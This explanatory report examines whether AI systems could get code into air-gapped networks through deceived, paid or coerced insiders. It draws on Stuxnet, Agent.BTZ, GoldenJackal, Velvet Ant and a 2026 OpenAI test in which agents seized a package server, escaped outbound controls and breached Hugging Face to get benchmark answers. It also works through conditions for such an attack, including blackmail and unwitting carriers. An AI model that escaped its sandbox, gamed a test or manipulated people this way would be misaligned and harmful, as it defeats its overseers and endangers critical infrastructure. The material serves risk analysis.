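# Could an AI use people to get into air-gapped systems?

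## Isolated networks and why an AI would need a person to reach them

An air-gapped computer system has no wired or wireless connection to outside networks, so nothing sent over the internet can reach it. Operators use air gaps to protect systems whose failure or exposure would do serious harm, such as military networks and the safety systems of nuclear power plants. Even an isolated machine needs software updates, so people carry data in and out on removable media such as USB drives and discs. An attacker who wants to put code on the machine needs one of those people, or someone else who can get to it.

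Until recently that attacker was always a human organisation, usually an intelligence service. AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws with little human help, and can write to, hire and pay people online. An AI might therefore be able to get its code into an isolated system by deceiving, paying or threatening someone with physical access to it.

### Air gaps and software barriers

The standard definition of an air gap includes a human carrier. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an air gap as a separation between two systems that have no physical connection and exchange data only by hand, under human control. Its example is a person carrying a disk across a room from one computer to another. A wireless link would also disqualify a system, since data crosses it without anyone's involvement.

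The Cipher Brief, in an article from about 2017, listed the usual owners of isolated networks: military units, intelligence agencies, and companies in transport, energy and finance. Nuclear power is the best documented civilian case. The US regulator, the NRC, says in its *Backgrounder on Cyber Security* that the digital equipment critical to a plant's safety and security has no link to external networks. The industry's trade body, NEI, explains in *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants* that some of that equipment sits behind a true air gap and some behind hardware that does a similar job, such as a data diode, which lets data flow in only one direction. If the diode points outwards, engineers can watch a reactor from an office network, but nobody in the office can send anything back through it. For an attacker trying to get code in, there is little difference between this and a true air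 gap.

Most network segregation (any separation of one network from another) is much weaker than an air gap. In its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), which covers the computers that run industrial equipment, the US standards agency NIST describes firewalls as typically the main protection for such equipment. A firewall inspects traffic and passes whatever its rules allow. According to the guide, cost and business demands also often force a connection between industrial and office networks. Some networks described as air-gapped are not really isolated. FCW's *Do air gaps protect nuke power plant systems?* (2015) summarised a study by the think tank Chatham House, which concluded that air gaps at civilian nuclear sites do not guarantee isolation from the internet.

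A firewall is a program, so it can have bugs, and the people who configure it can make mistakes. A physical gap has no software to get wrong, but it stops working as a barrier when somebody carries something across it or plugs something in.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit software flaws, in what OpenAI (2026) called a "highly isolated environment". The agents being tested (models that use tools to work through a task on their own) had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal copy of Artifactory, a commercial program that fetched software packages from outside for them. Artifactory was therefore connected to both the agents and the internet, and only software separated the two.

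OpenAI's August technical report gives the sequence of events. Agents had been misusing Artifactory since the spring, at first by leaving notes in it for one another, and by late June they had administrator rights over it. OpenAI took the program offline on 5 July, rebuilt it with fixes and resumed its cyber tests on the 7th. Agents were back on the public internet the next day, and on the 9th one of them got around OpenAI's outbound controls through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. On 10 July an agent found 14 user credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, exposed in a public dataset. By the 13th agents had run their own code on 41 of the company's production server processes and copied four private code repositories. They went from a single foothold to administrative control across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI did not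 connect the intrusion to its own models until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

The agents were trying to get the answers to the test. Among its 898 tasks there were 198 that no model had solved in OpenAI's trials, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board were among these. OpenAI ran the agents without many of the safeguards in its commercial products, so the episode is better evidence of what such models can do than of their usual behaviour.

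Later that month, a software barrier failed without an attack. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, a firm that tests models for it, had told the models in one exercise that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

*Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Harpreet Sidhu of the consultancy Accenture, who argues that such tests now need a true air gap. Rafe Pilling of the security firm Sophos took the same view in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*. OpenAI's own remedies include narrower outbound access, stronger sandboxes, two independent layers of network isolation and closer monitoring, but not a physically disconnected test site. According to the company's account of the original design, some of the work needed software packages from outside, which may explain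 the omission. With an air gap, an employee would have to carry those packages in.

### Why skill at finding flaws is not enough

AI is now very good at finding software flaws. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, former US officials Ben Buchanan (who advises Anthropic) and Michael Sulmeyer discuss how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found a 27-year-old bug in open-source code that specialists had thought was secure.

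A flaw is a mistake in how a program handles what it receives, so an attacker has to send the program something to exploit it. In the July intrusion, an agent did this each time by sending a request or a file to a service that mishandled it. Without a connection, the request never arrives, however bad the program's code is. NIST points out that industrial equipment often stays in use for a long time because replacing it is too costly or too difficult, and that older equipment is at greater risk of attack. Isolation may therefore be protecting machines that would soon be compromised without it, which would make a successful delivery more valuable to an attacker.

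Researchers have found exotic ways for data to cross an air gap. Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University described one to The Cipher Brief, in which malware blinks a computer's hard-drive light too fast for the eye to follow and a camera outside the window records the signal. Such methods take data out of a machine that malware already controls, so they can't be used to get the malware there in the first place. Guri conceded that the subject is largely academic. Oren Falkowitz, a former member of the US National Security Agency's hacking unit, told the same publication that manipulating people is "the best way into an air-gapped network".

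### Who carries it in, and why they agree

An insider here means anyone with authorised access to a site, a system or its supplies, including contractors. A carrier is a person who brings data, code or a device into an isolated system, knowingly or not. A hired proxy is an outsider paid to do a physical task for someone they may never meet. A handler is whoever recruits, instructs and pays an insider or proxy. One person can fill more than one role. For example, a technician who loads a corrupted update is both an insider and a carrier, and may have no handler. A hired proxy usually has no badge, so they may get an item to the car park or an employee's letterbox, but not to the machine.

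An AI could get a person's help through deception, payment or coercion, and each method has different drawbacks. A deceived employee has nothing to confess, but will only do things that look normal for the job. A paid employee may deliberately take steps that no honest employee would, but knows that something is wrong and could report it, or may take the money and do nothing. Criminals already recruit employees by payment, through brokers and by deceit, according to Help Net Security's *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll* (2026). Coercion requires leverage over the victim, and it gives them a strong reason to go to the police. An AI that can break into connected systems might find that leverage there. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *6 Things to Know about the 2020 Cyberattack and Nuclear Power Plants* warns that a plant's office network could yield personal information that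 could be used for blackmail.

An AI could use payment and deception together. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* (2026) describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can post paid errands such as delivering items or photographing sites. A worker who takes such a job may receive the promised pay but be deceived about the errand's purpose.

### Six conditions for an attack through a person

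Whoever is behind it, an attack of this kind has to meet six conditions.

1. Find a person with access. The attacker must learn who operates, services or supplies the system. Staff lists and contracts tend to sit on connected office machines, so here an AI's hacking skill does count.

2. Reach that person, through a channel they will answer. This is probably the easiest condition for an AI. An agent has already sent malicious files to real people during a British government safety test, as Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026) reported.

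3. Win their cooperation, which means an act and not just a friendly reply.

4. Get the item past site controls. NIST recommends locked equipment cabinets, badge readers and cameras. US nuclear plants also have strict rules on thumb drives and laptops, according to NEI's *Cybersecurity*, and scan updates before loading them.

5. Have the payload (the code or device that does the attacker's work) function unaided on unfamiliar equipment. At Hugging Face the agents had constant feedback: a script on the captured machines fetched new commands every five seconds and sent back the results, so a failed attempt cost almost nothing. A payload behind an air gap gets no such help. It may also meet a bespoke system, built for one site and barely documented in public, or a machine set to run only approved programs.

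6. Avoid discovery for long enough. How long depends on the aim, since sabotage may need only a moment and spying may need months. Industrial networks carry such repetitive traffic that anything new tends to stand out, as NIST notes. Noticing is not the same as stopping, however. An alarm at OpenAI on 27 June led staff to the agents' activity, and they let the test continue.

All six conditions have to hold, which quickly lowers the odds of success. For illustration, if an attacker had a 70 per cent chance of meeting each condition and the chances were independent, the attack would succeed about 12 per cent of the time (0.7 to the sixth power).

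That calculation assumes a single try, but an AI can approach many people with little effort. If one person in fifty would say yes, a hundred approaches give an 87 per cent chance of at least one yes (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). But if one in twenty would report the approach to a security officer, the chance that none of the hundred does so is about 0.6 per cent (0.95¹⁰⁰). One report would not necessarily stop the attempt, since the officer may not see what it is part of. Approaching people in bulk therefore makes the third condition easier to meet and the sixth harder, and it doesn't help with site controls or the payload.

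### Autonomous and directed AI

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set the agents a test, but no person chose their target or method. This report calls an AI autonomous in that sense. An autonomous AI doesn't need lasting goals of its own, and those agents seem to have had none beyond getting a good score.

Directed AI carries out attacks for people who want them. According to Help Net Security, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations in September 2025, and the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Criminals also use AI this way. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attacker whose agents broke into a company's network and did about two weeks of human work in less time.

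A state that directs an AI can supply what the AI lacks, such as officers to meet a recruit in person or a copy of the target's equipment for testing the payload. An autonomous AI would have to obtain all of that through a network connection. It would also have to avoid detection by both its developer and the target's guards. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An AI installed inside a classified network is already on the far side of the gap.

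As of December 2026, there is no publicly known case of an AI, autonomous or directed, recruiting an insider to carry anything across an air gap. Human intelligence services have done it, most famously to get the Stuxnet worm into Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* reports a recent case that involved both an insider and an AI. US prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer hid a recording device in an executive conference room after someone used an account belonging to the engineer's spouse to ask a chatbot about building and concealing such a device. If the allegation is true, the plan was made by a human, and the AI did not recruit anyone.

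The lack of a known case is only weak reassurance. Organisations with isolated networks have little reason to publicise a breach, and a carrier who dealt with a handler only by text message might never find out whether the handler was human.

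## Natanz: an engineer recruited to bring malware into an isolated plant

In the late 2000s, Stuxnet wrecked centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Neither the United States nor Israel has acknowledged making it, but Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program* reports that most experts attribute it to a joint sabotage campaign, Operation Olympic Games. The plant had no internet connection, as NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019) notes. For years after researchers discovered the worm in 2010, nobody outside the operation could explain how it had got in.

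Most of what is now public on that question comes from Huib Modderkolk, a reporter at the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant. In 2019 Modderkolk and the American journalist Kim Zetter reported that an Iranian engineer had carried the worm into the plant. In January 2024, after two years of further work, Modderkolk named a different man, the Dutch engineer Erik van Sabben. Other outlets have mostly retold these two reports, so wide coverage does not mean the story is well confirmed.

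### From the first request to the damage

*Revealed* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019) reports that in 2004 the CIA and Israel's Mossad asked the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, for help. According to the IT magazine Computable, they chose the Dutch because a small service would attract less attention and because the Dutch knew Iran's centrifuges, which used a process that had leaked from the Netherlands in the 1970s. Barth reports in *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel plant* that the Dutch could also follow what Iran was buying, because they had hacked and infiltrated a network that supplied the Iranian and Libyan nuclear programmes. Germany provided the specifications of the Siemens control systems that ran the centrifuges.

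In the 2019 account, the AIVD's Iranian engineer first collected data about the plant, which the developers used to write code for its equipment. Later he went in posing as a mechanic from a front company and introduced the worm with a USB stick. He either plugged it in himself or infected the computer of another engineer, who unknowingly spread the worm. The Times of Israel reported that one intelligence source called him the most important way of getting the virus into Natanz.

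In the 2024 account, the AIVD recruited van Sabben in 2005, when he was 36 and working for a heavy transport company in Dubai. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware Into Iranian* describes him as well suited to the job because he had a technical background, did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife. His work also gave him the opportunity to deliver special equipment to Iran, according to Babel. His employer, TTS International, traded with the country despite sanctions. Its director told de Volkskrant that he had known nothing of the AIVD connection but could believe it of van Sabben, who "wasn't afraid to try things", as quoted in Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024).

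| | 2019 report | 2024 report |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Unnamed Iranian engineer | Erik van Sabben, Dutch engineer |
| Way into the plant | Posed as a mechanic from a front company | Installed equipment while working for a Dubai transport firm |
| What he brought | USB stick | Water pump, or equipment fitted to one |
| Date of delivery | September 2007 | 2007 |

The worm closed the exit valves on certain centrifuges, trapping gas and raising the pressure until the machines broke. It could also make centrifuges spin out of control. The effects appeared eight months after van Sabben installed the equipment, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *The Stuxnet Mystery... Dutch Engineer Disrupted Iranian Uranium Enrichment*. Operators saw nothing wrong on their screens because the malware replayed sensor readings recorded weeks earlier. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) recounts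 that managers blamed the breakages on human error.

Nobody outside Iran knows exactly how many centrifuges Stuxnet broke. Aanonsen estimates over a thousand, while Bob, in *Secret Dutch mole aided Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuke program*, puts the number at around 2,000. Iran's president at the time, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted only to problems with "a limited number". Estimates of the delay to the nuclear programme run from 18 months to several years.

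Van Sabben died in a motorcycle crash near his home in Dubai, and the CIA and Mossad then lost access to the plant. Cyber Daily suggests this may be why they upgraded the worm to spread by itself. The first known victims of the later versions, in 2009 and 2010, included Iranian engineering firms that installed industrial control systems. The attackers seem to have counted on the firms' staff to carry the worm to Natanz unknowingly. The worm also reached hundreds of thousands of other devices around the world.

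### What remains disputed

No government has confirmed any of this. Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA at the time, told de Volkskrant that the subject was still secret. In written answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP)*, 2024), the Dutch interior minister declined to discuss the alleged Dutch role, citing a legal duty of secrecy. The parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services held an extra meeting about it on 18 January 2024 and afterwards saw no reason to ask further questions, according to the Tweede Kamer's record. Wouter Scherpenisse, a legal researcher interviewed for Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation*, says nobody can be certain that the AIVD took an active part.

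The 2024 report draws on more sources, with 43 interviewees, 19 of them from the Dutch services, compared with four intelligence sources in 2019. But there may have been more than one carrier. In 2008, two years before Stuxnet became public, the Dutch newspaper De Telegraaf reported that the AIVD had run an operation to infiltrate and sabotage Iran's arms industry. The passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Sabotage! Dutch-style* (2008) says the service had just recalled one of the agents involved, which implies that there were others. A USB stick and a contaminated pump could both have been used, at different times.

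DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) reports that van Sabben died two years after the sabotage, while SecurityWeek reports that he died two weeks after it. Cyber Daily's chronology probably explains the difference. It reports that van Sabben installed the pumps in 2007, visited his wife's family in Iran at the end of 2008, wanted to leave after a day, and died two weeks later. The two weeks would then count from the family visit, and his death would fall around January 2009. Cyber Daily also reports that the crash is not thought suspicious, but Computable says the opposite.

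Ralph Langner, who carried out one of the main analyses of Stuxnet, told SecurityWeek that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". A bare pump has nowhere to store a program. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that van Sabben brought in contaminated equipment and installed it on water pumps. That equipment could have carried Stuxnet if it included a computer or an electronic controller. Costin Raiu, a former research director at the security firm Kaspersky, thinks van Sabben may have delivered an early version, Stuxnet 0.5, which Hackread's *Dutch Intel Agent Deployed Stuxnet via Water Pump to Disable Iran's Nukes* describes as less damaging than later versions. If Raiu is right, those later versions may have caused much of the damage to the centrifuges.

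The price of $1 billion to $2 billion comes from a single remark Hayden reportedly made to one of the newspaper's sources. Raiu and Mikko Hypponen of the security firm WithSecure both doubt the figure. Outlets disagree about whether the money paid for the malware alone or for the whole operation.

It is also unclear whether van Sabben knew what he was carrying. According to Cyber Daily, he and the AIVD knew that the operation would delay Iran's nuclear programme, but not the specifics. His family told de Volkskrant that he seemed to panic around the time of the attack, so he may have understood enough to be frightened. If Cyber Daily's account is right, he was a willing agent who was deceived about the operation, and the Americans and Israelis withheld the specifics from his handlers too.

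### Why the payload worked without a connection

Programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that open valves and set motor speeds, ran the centrifuges at Natanz. Engineers configured the controllers from ordinary Windows computers. In *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), the political scientists Lindsay and Kello agree on little about the Stuxnet malware, but both say the flaws it exploited were on the Windows side of the system, not in the controllers. Lindsay adds that the Iranians had kept default passwords and left publicly known flaws unpatched.

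Getting onto the Windows machines was therefore a fairly general problem, since such computers are much the same everywhere. Damaging the centrifuges required detailed knowledge of Natanz, a bespoke system that ran partly on Iranian-made software. The developers had to know which controller worked which valve, how much pressure a centrifuge could take and what the operators would expect to see on their screens. Those details came from the Iranian engineer, if the 2019 account is right, and from the German and Dutch services.

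The developers also had time to test the worm. Aanonsen describes years of elaborate simulations before delivery. American officials told the New York Times in 2012 that the developers had tried the code on real centrifuges of the same type, which Libya had handed over when it gave up its nuclear programme. The developers had made and corrected most of their mistakes before anyone carried the worm into Natanz. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, by contrast, could fail on the live target and try again within seconds.

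An attacker who knows little about a custom-built plant may therefore have to cross the air gap twice, first to bring information out and then to bring code in. The first crossing is sometimes avoidable, because suppliers and contractors keep manuals and drawings on connected computers. The Natanz attackers had the manufacturer's specifications from Germany but reportedly still wanted data from someone inside.

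### Does Stuxnet show that such attacks are hard?

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Jon Lindsay argued that turning code into a weapon is so complex that attack is harder, and defence more feasible, than people generally assume. He thought that only states that are already powerful gain from cyber weapons, and that they gain only a little. He was disagreeing with the many analysts who took Stuxnet as proof that cyber weapons are cheap, favour the attacker and let weak actors hurt strong ones.

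In the 2014 exchange, Lindsay cited the years of planning and reconnaissance, and the $300 million that the Bush administration reportedly authorised for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. That sum is far below the figure attributed to Hayden, but it leaves out the expertise and infrastructure that the American and Israeli agencies already had. Lindsay also noted that the payload reduced the plant's efficiency when it might have caused a catastrophic breakdown. This suggests to him that the planners worried about getting caught, and that the secrecy which made the attack possible also limited what it could do.

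Lucas Kello replied that the technology spreads, and that its greatest effect may be to bring in attackers other than states. He listed attacks of increasing severity on Estonia, Georgia, Natanz and the world's largest oil company, where the Shamoon virus disabled tens of thousands of machines. The lack of a worse attack might only mean that those capable of one feared retaliation. His list shows that attackers were growing bolder, but it is weaker evidence about air gaps, because the attacks on Estonia and Georgia came over the internet and Shamoon struck an office network.

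In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Rebecca Slayton (2017) analysed the costs and benefits of Stuxnet and reached a conclusion closer to Lindsay's. She found that the attacker's advantage shrinks when the target is physical infrastructure rather than an information network, and that much depends on how capable each side's organisations are.

A weakness in Lindsay's case is that such an attack could cost less than the United States and Israel spent. They wanted to damage centrifuges slowly, for years, without Iran noticing. Lennart Maschmeyer, whose work Aanonsen summarises, describes a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, in which improving one tends to worsen the others. An attacker who wanted to break a machine once, and did not mind being discovered afterwards, could give up much of the control and so prepare less, but would still need to know what breaks the machine.

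Lindsay (2025), in *Age of Deception*, argues that success in secret operations depends less on sophisticated technology than on political context, and he doubts that AI will change this. Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, disagrees in *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests* (2026). He reports that the average gap between the first report of a flaw and its first exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 2.6 days in 2026, while organisations still take about eight months to patch. He also cites a finding that people click on AI-generated phishing messages nearly half the time, more than four times as often as on traditional ones.

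These are large changes, and they weaken any claim that a state would need years to write the code for another Stuxnet. But they involve attacks on connected organisations, often chosen simply because they were vulnerable. Healey himself accepts Lindsay's conclusions about high-end operations against well-defended targets, and Natanz was well defended despite its default passwords.

### The six conditions at Natanz

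An AI could most obviously speed up the operation by finding a person with access. The CIA and Mossad relied on an allied service with the right contacts. But much of what made van Sabben suitable was ordinary facts about him: his trade, his wife's nationality and his employer, which shipped heavy equipment to Iran. An AI could search business records and social media for similar people in hours.

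Reaching such a person would be about as quick. Van Sabben worked for a transport company that did business across borders, so a message from a stranger offering a job would probably have looked routine.

Van Sabben's cooperation depended on who was asking. The AIVD was his own country's intelligence service, and he could reasonably expect it to look after him, or at least his family, if something went wrong. An AI could write a plausible cover story, claim to represent a government, and keep up a correspondence for as long as necessary. But someone about to risk prison or death in Iran would have good reason to insist on meeting someone in person first. A state directing the AI could send one of its own people, while an autonomous AI would have to find someone to pose as a government representative, adding another person who might reveal the operation.

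Standing mattered most at the site controls, which these men passed because they appeared to have work to do at Natanz. An AI could produce the paperwork for a front company in an afternoon, but it could not produce a history of deliveries or people in Iran who already knew the engineer. About two years passed between van Sabben's recruitment and the delivery, and faster research or better writing would not necessarily have shortened that by much.

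AI models can already find unknown flaws in widely used software, and they could probably write the part of Stuxnet that spread through Windows in a small fraction of the time it originally took. They could also help with simulations if they had good data about the plant. Getting that data would take longer, as would getting real centrifuges to check the simulations against.

The attackers needed both code and people to avoid discovery. The false sensor readings hid the sabotage from the operators, and an AI that knew what normal readings looked like could write code that does the same. But the attackers' access depended on very few people, perhaps only one, and it ended when van Sabben died. They used a version that spread by itself in place of a trusted carrier, and that version escaped from Iran and led researchers to the worm.

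## Isolated networks breached without a recruited insider

After the CIA and Mossad lost van Sabben, they seem to have relied on contractors who didn't know they were carrying Stuxnet. Attackers have got into other isolated networks in much the same way. If an attacker can get code onto the USB drive or laptop of someone who brings in updates or makes repairs, that person unknowingly carries it across the gap during normal work.

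In November 2026 the head of the Indian Air Force, Ashutosh Dixit, said that insiders threaten India's defence networks because the networks' air gaps rule out an ordinary cyberattack, according to Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms*. The Cipher Brief argues, however, that recruiting an insider is often the worse option for an attacker, because it takes longer than other approaches and tends to work only once, whereas an employee who regularly moves files across the gap can give the attacker access repeatedly.

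### Agent.BTZ

In 2008 someone at a US base in the Middle East plugged a USB drive into a military laptop. Agent.BTZ, a worm on the drive, copied itself onto the network of US Central Command, which directs American forces in the region. It spread unnoticed through classified and unclassified systems and opened a route for data to reach servers under foreign control. Hindustan Times reports that William Lynn, a US deputy secretary of defence who later wrote about the infection, called it "the most significant breach of US military computers ever".

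Lynn wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the drive, but he did not name the agency or the person who plugged it in. The Cipher Brief blames Russia. Researchers disagree about whether Turla, a hacking group often linked to Russia, made the worm. In a conference talk, Guri (2018) said that someone had left the drive in the base's car park, but Hindustan Times's summary of Lynn's account does not mention this. The attackers needed someone near the base to drop the drive if Guri is right, but nobody there if the worm was already on a drive that a soldier used for work.

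No public account suggests that anyone bribed or recruited the person with the drive. The Pentagon still took nearly a year to clean up, according to Guri, or 14 months, according to The Cipher Brief.

### Malware built to cross air gaps

The Slovak security firm ESET (2021) compared all the publicly known malware that could pass information across an air gap. It counted 17 families over about 15 years. All of them attacked Windows computers, did some kind of spying, and used USB drives to cross the gap. ESET found no confirmed attack that used the exotic methods researchers have demonstrated, such as sending data through blinking lights.

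Most of the malware families let the attacker work entirely remotely. The attacker first infected an internet-connected computer at the target organisation. Where ESET could tell how, the attacker had used a common method, such as an email with a malicious attachment. When an employee plugged a USB drive into that computer, the malware copied itself onto the drive, and the employee later took the drive to the isolated network while moving files as usual. Some families exploited a Windows flaw to run as soon as the drive was plugged in there, while others needed the employee to open what looked like a normal document or installer.

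A smaller number of malware families did not use an internet-connected computer. ESET concludes that these relied on an operator or collaborator at the site, who prepared the drive and in some cases deliberately started the program.

The review probably understates how often attackers had someone on site. Security firms find much new malware through reports that their products send back from customers' computers, and machines behind an air gap send none. The firms are therefore more likely to discover an operation that also infects an office computer than one run by a person inside. Even among the known families, several were active for many years before anyone exposed them. Four of the 17 emerged in the first half of 2020, which may only mean that researchers had got better at finding them, though SecurityWeek took it as proof of growing interest in isolated systems.

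ESET's definition also partly explains why it found that every family was for spying. ESET counted malware only if it had a hidden way to send information back out across the gap. That would exclude code that somebody carries in to break a machine and that never sends anything back. ESET did find sabotage functions in at least one family, but its review can't show how common pure sabotage is.

### GoldenJackal

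A later case shows that the method still works against governments. According to Help Net Security's *GoldenJackal APT group breaches air-gapped systems in Europe*, GoldenJackal, a group that spies on government and diplomatic organisations, attacked the air-gapped systems of a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019. It used similar tools against a government organisation in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024.

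ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) explains that once one of the group's tools was running on a computer, it could carry out its next task without further action from the user. The group therefore did not have to deceive a user at every step. In the later attacks, it used some infected machines to collect files, some to pass commands and settings to other machines, and some to send stolen data out.

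Nobody has tied GoldenJackal to a particular state. In ESET's *Mind the (air) gap*, the only clue to its origin is a phrase in the code that two other groups also use, which may mean that the developers speak Russian.

ESET says that breaking into an air-gapped network takes far more resources than breaking into a connected one, and that only advanced persistent threat groups (skilled, patient hacking teams, usually backed by a state) have built tools for it. Some of those resources go into writing and maintaining the software, and AI is reducing the amount needed for that. AI does less to shorten the wait for an employee to carry a drive across the air gap.

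### The dropped-drive experiment

Another way to get malware onto a computer is to leave infected USB drives where people will find them. Security testers had long claimed that this works, and Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues tested it properly in *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find* (2016). In April 2015 they left 297 drives at 30 places on the University of Illinois campus in Urbana-Champaign, including car parks, corridors, classrooms and pavements. Some drives had keys attached or a return address, some were labelled "confidential" or "final exam solutions", and some had no label. When someone opened a file on an internet-connected computer, the file contacted the researchers' server and offered a survey, but ran no code on the machine.

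People picked up 290 of the drives (98 per cent) and opened files on 135 (45 per cent). Someone could have plugged in a drive without opening a file, so the researchers put the success rate at between 45 and 98 per cent. The upper figure is too high, because by the paper's own count people returned 36 drives without connecting them, which lowers the maximum to about 86 per cent. Someone connected the first drive within six minutes, and the median time to connection was 6.9 hours. News reports often give the success rate as 48 per cent, a figure that also appears in *Concerns about usb security are real*, a blog post by one of the researchers (Bursztein, 2016).

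Tempting labels did not significantly change how often people opened files on the drives. People opened files on 29 per cent of the drives with a return address and 45 per cent of the unlabelled ones, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Of the 62 people who gave valid survey answers, 68 per cent said they had wanted to return the drive and 18 per cent said they were curious. About two thirds had taken no precautions. A few, including one who wrote "I sacrificed a university computer", had deliberately used a computer they did not mind losing.

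These rates are a poor guide to what would happen at a military base or a power plant. Anyone can walk onto a campus and drop a drive, but at a guarded site an outsider may get no further than the car park. Most survey respondents were students, only seven were staff, and none were faculty. Employees of a guarded site may have had training about unknown drives, could lose their jobs for using one, and may work on computers that don't accept them. Rates also vary between ordinary places. Tischer and colleagues cite a study commissioned by the trade association CompTIA, in which people opened files on only 17 per cent of 200 drives left in public spaces in four cities.

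The experiment also couldn't have detected a drive crossing an air gap, since the files could only contact the server from a computer with an internet connection. It is better evidence about the first stage of the attacks ESET described, in which the attacker infects a connected computer used by someone who also has access to the isolated network. An employee who would never plug an unfamiliar drive into a control-room machine might still plug it into a home or office computer.

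Dropping drives also attracts attention. People returned 54 of them (18 per cent) to the researchers, mostly through lost-property contacts and IT staff. By the second day, students were discussing the drives on Facebook and Reddit. If people at a guarded site treated ten dropped drives the same way, and each finder acted independently, somebody would almost certainly open a file (1 − 0.55¹⁰, or 99.7 per cent), but there would also be an 86 per cent chance that somebody handed a drive in (1 − 0.82¹⁰). An AI would also need a person to drop the drives, but not to send an email.

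### Velvet Ant and the connecting server

In June 2026 the security firm Sygnia published an investigation it called Operation Highland. Velvet Ant, a hacking group linked to China, had spied on the critical infrastructure network of a large, unnamed organisation for nearly ten years. Much of the coverage treated this as a breach of an air-gapped network. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Autopsy*, called the network air-gapped, and iThome's *中國駭客組織Velvet Ant滲透關鍵基礎設施，潛伏隔離網路環境近十年* (2026) described it as completely isolated from the internet.

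Sygnia describes the network more narrowly, as a "segregated environment", and says that the attackers never needed a direct connection to it (quoted in Toulas, 2026, *Chinese hackers hijack auth flow, spy on isolated network for a decade*). They connected indirectly, first breaking into servers that faced the internet, by means that Sygnia does not explain, according to Help Net Security's *China-linked spies backdoored authentication stack to stay hidden for years*. From there they reached an internal server that could log in to machines on the protected network. After that, they only had to send a request to a public web server to run a command inside the protected network.

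There was therefore no air gap in the strict sense, because a machine could communicate with both sides, as the Artifactory program could in OpenAI's test.

What the attackers did after they got in also shows how useful a live connection is. They replaced the software that checks logins with altered versions that let them in with a secret password and, in many cases, recorded other people's passwords. Sygnia found nine variants of one component. The attackers could send commands when they chose. The median espionage intrusion lasts 122 days, according to a Mandiant figure cited in Centrum.cz's *Čínští hackeři pronikli do sítě bez přístupu k internetu*, and they stayed about thirty times as long. The lack of internet access hindered the defenders more than the intruders. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016* that most systems on the network could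 not download clean replacements for the altered software, and a faulty replacement could have locked the administrators out.

Velvet Ant's intrusion is therefore good evidence that a network labelled air-gapped may not be, though it does little to show that attackers can get past a real air gap. An AI that found a server like this would not need to deceive or pay anyone. Rob Hughes, RSA's security chief, told Muncaster that AI can shorten Velvet Ant's work and reduce the skill it requires. That is plausible here because every step took place on connected computers.

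A connection can also appear without the operator's knowledge. At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, someone had attached a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, to the network without permission. In April 2018 a hacker got in through it, stayed for about ten months and took some 500 megabytes of data, Hindustan Times reports. The laboratory's network was not air-gapped, but attaching a similar device with a wireless link to an air-gapped network would end its isolation.

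### What an AI could do with an unwitting carrier

If a network is truly air-gapped, an AI would have to get its code onto something that a person carries across. It could start by breaking into the office computer of an employee or supplier who regularly moves files to the isolated network. This might take no more deception than an email attachment that looks like a routine invoice. A recruited accomplice would have to believe a cover story, accept a risk and then go through with the act, but someone who unknowingly carries the code during their normal work does not have to do any of this.

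Of the six conditions set out earlier, the attacker would no longer have to meet the one requiring someone's cooperation. That alone does not help much. If each condition has a 70 per cent chance of being met, the chance of success rises from about 12 per cent to 17 per cent (0.7⁵). The gain in secrecy could be larger. Someone who turns down a bribe can describe the offer to a security officer, but an employee who deletes a suspicious email may never mention it. If the IT department does find malware on an office computer, it may clean the machine without realising that the isolated network was the target. An AI could therefore make many such attempts with less risk than by offering money to the same number of people.

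An attacker that relies on an unwitting carrier gives up a lot of control. It cannot choose when the code arrives, because that depends on when someone next needs to carry a drive across, and a maintenance visit may be months away. The employee may also plug the drive into the wrong machine or use a different drive. Some sites scan or ban removable media, which can stop the code.

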